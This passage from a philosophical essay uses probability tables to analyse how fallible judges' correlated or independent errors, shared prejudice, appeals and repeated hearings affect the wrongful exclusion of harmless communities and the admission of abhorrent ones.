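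Harmless communities might accept fallible judges for the same reason, if each gained more from protection against abhorrent neighbours than it lost from its own risk of exclusion. In that case, the number of communities would not matter. But K knows that its doctrine makes it a likely suspect, so it may expect to lose more than it gains from the arrangement even if it is harmless.

### One blind spot, many verdicts

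So far, the judges' mistakes have mostly been independent. That assumption is reasonable if they occasionally misread a document, but it fails if they all share a moral prejudice, because it would affect every case. The table compares 100 harmless claimants who each face a 1% risk of exclusion.

| | Independent errors | Fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful exclusions | 1 | 1 |
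| Chance of none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of exactly one | 37% | 0% |
| Chance of two or more | 26% | 1% |
| Chance of excluding all 100 | practically zero | 1% |

Suppose judges assess 100 acceptable claimants, with a 1% chance of wrongly excluding each. They would exclude at least one 63% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 1% of the time if their errors were fully correlated. Judges who only wanted to avoid any wrongful exclusion would therefore prefer correlated errors. Judges who cared most about variety would prefer independent errors, because correlated errors bring a 1% chance of excluding everyone. For wrongful inclusions that could spread, correlated errors are better. If 100 abhorrent claimants each had a 1% chance of being wrongly included, independent errors would let in at least one of them 63% of the time, and fully correlated errors only 1% of the time. Judges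 who fear both a uniform future and a single catastrophic inclusion therefore have reasons to want independent errors and reasons to want correlated ones.

The expected number stays at one only if the 1% already includes the risk of a shared prejudice. If the judges make ordinary mistakes in 1% of cases, but there is also a 5% chance that a prejudice leads them to exclude every claimant of a certain kind, each harmless claimant of that kind faces a risk of about 6%. A long record of unanimous verdicts would be only weak evidence against such a prejudice, because judges who shared it would also agree.

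A shared prejudice also weakens the argument that the risk is fair because everyone faces it. Rüger changes the vaccine example so that tests have already shown which thousand children the vaccine will fail to protect, but a computer fault has lost their names. Each child still seems to have a 99.9% chance of surviving, yet those thousand are certain to die. Rüger argues that losing the names cannot make the vaccine acceptable. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends the related view that a person's complaint is weaker if the harm was objectively unlikely, but not if we merely didn't know whom it would strike. If the judges are prejudiced against communities like K, K never had a good chance of a fair verdict, even if nobody knew about the prejudice, so on this view K's complaint keeps its full strength.

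### Panels, appeals and reopened cases

The judges can change their error rates by changing who decides and how often. Suppose each panel excludes 10% of harmless claimants and admits 20% of abhorrent ones, and all the panels' errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmless claimants excluded | Abhorrent claimants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One panel decides | 10% | 20% |
| An excluded claimant may appeal once | 1% | 36% |
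| The accusers may appeal once | 19% | 4% |
| A majority of three panels decides | 3% | 10% |
| The accusers may demand up to ten hearings | 65% | almost none |
| An excluded claimant may demand up to ten hearings | almost none | 89% |

An appeal that only one side can use reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, much as a change of threshold would. Deciding by a majority of three panels uses more information and so reduces both kinds, provided the panels make different mistakes. If they share a blind spot, the second and third panels will repeat the first one's error, so it would be better to choose them from communities with very different histories.

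The others could also let ten separate bodies each decide who may settle in its own region. A claimant would then need only one body to admit it, so the figures would be the same as in the last row. Harmless communities would almost always find somewhere to settle, and so would most abhorrent ones. This arrangement would protect variety well but be disastrous if an abhorrent community could spread from one region to the rest.

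If the accusers can demand a new hearing whenever they like, they will eventually get an exclusion by luck. The judges can prevent this by rehearing a case only when there is new evidence, and by weighing that evidence together with everything they already know. Suppose that 100 communities, like K, are each 30% likely to be abhorrent, so that on average 30 of them are. The judges exclude a community once its probability of being abhorrent reaches 91%. If their probabilities are accurate, at least ten in every eleven communities that ever reach this threshold will be abhorrent. Since only 30 are abhorrent on average, the judges can expect to exclude at most three of the 70 harmless ones, or about 4%, however many reviews they hold. With a threshold of 50%, the limit would be 30 of the 70, or 43%.

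This limit holds only while the question stays the same. If K's descendants kept revising their doctrine over millions of years, the judges would have to ask each time whether the new K was abhorrent, and a harmless K's risk of exclusion would start to build up again.
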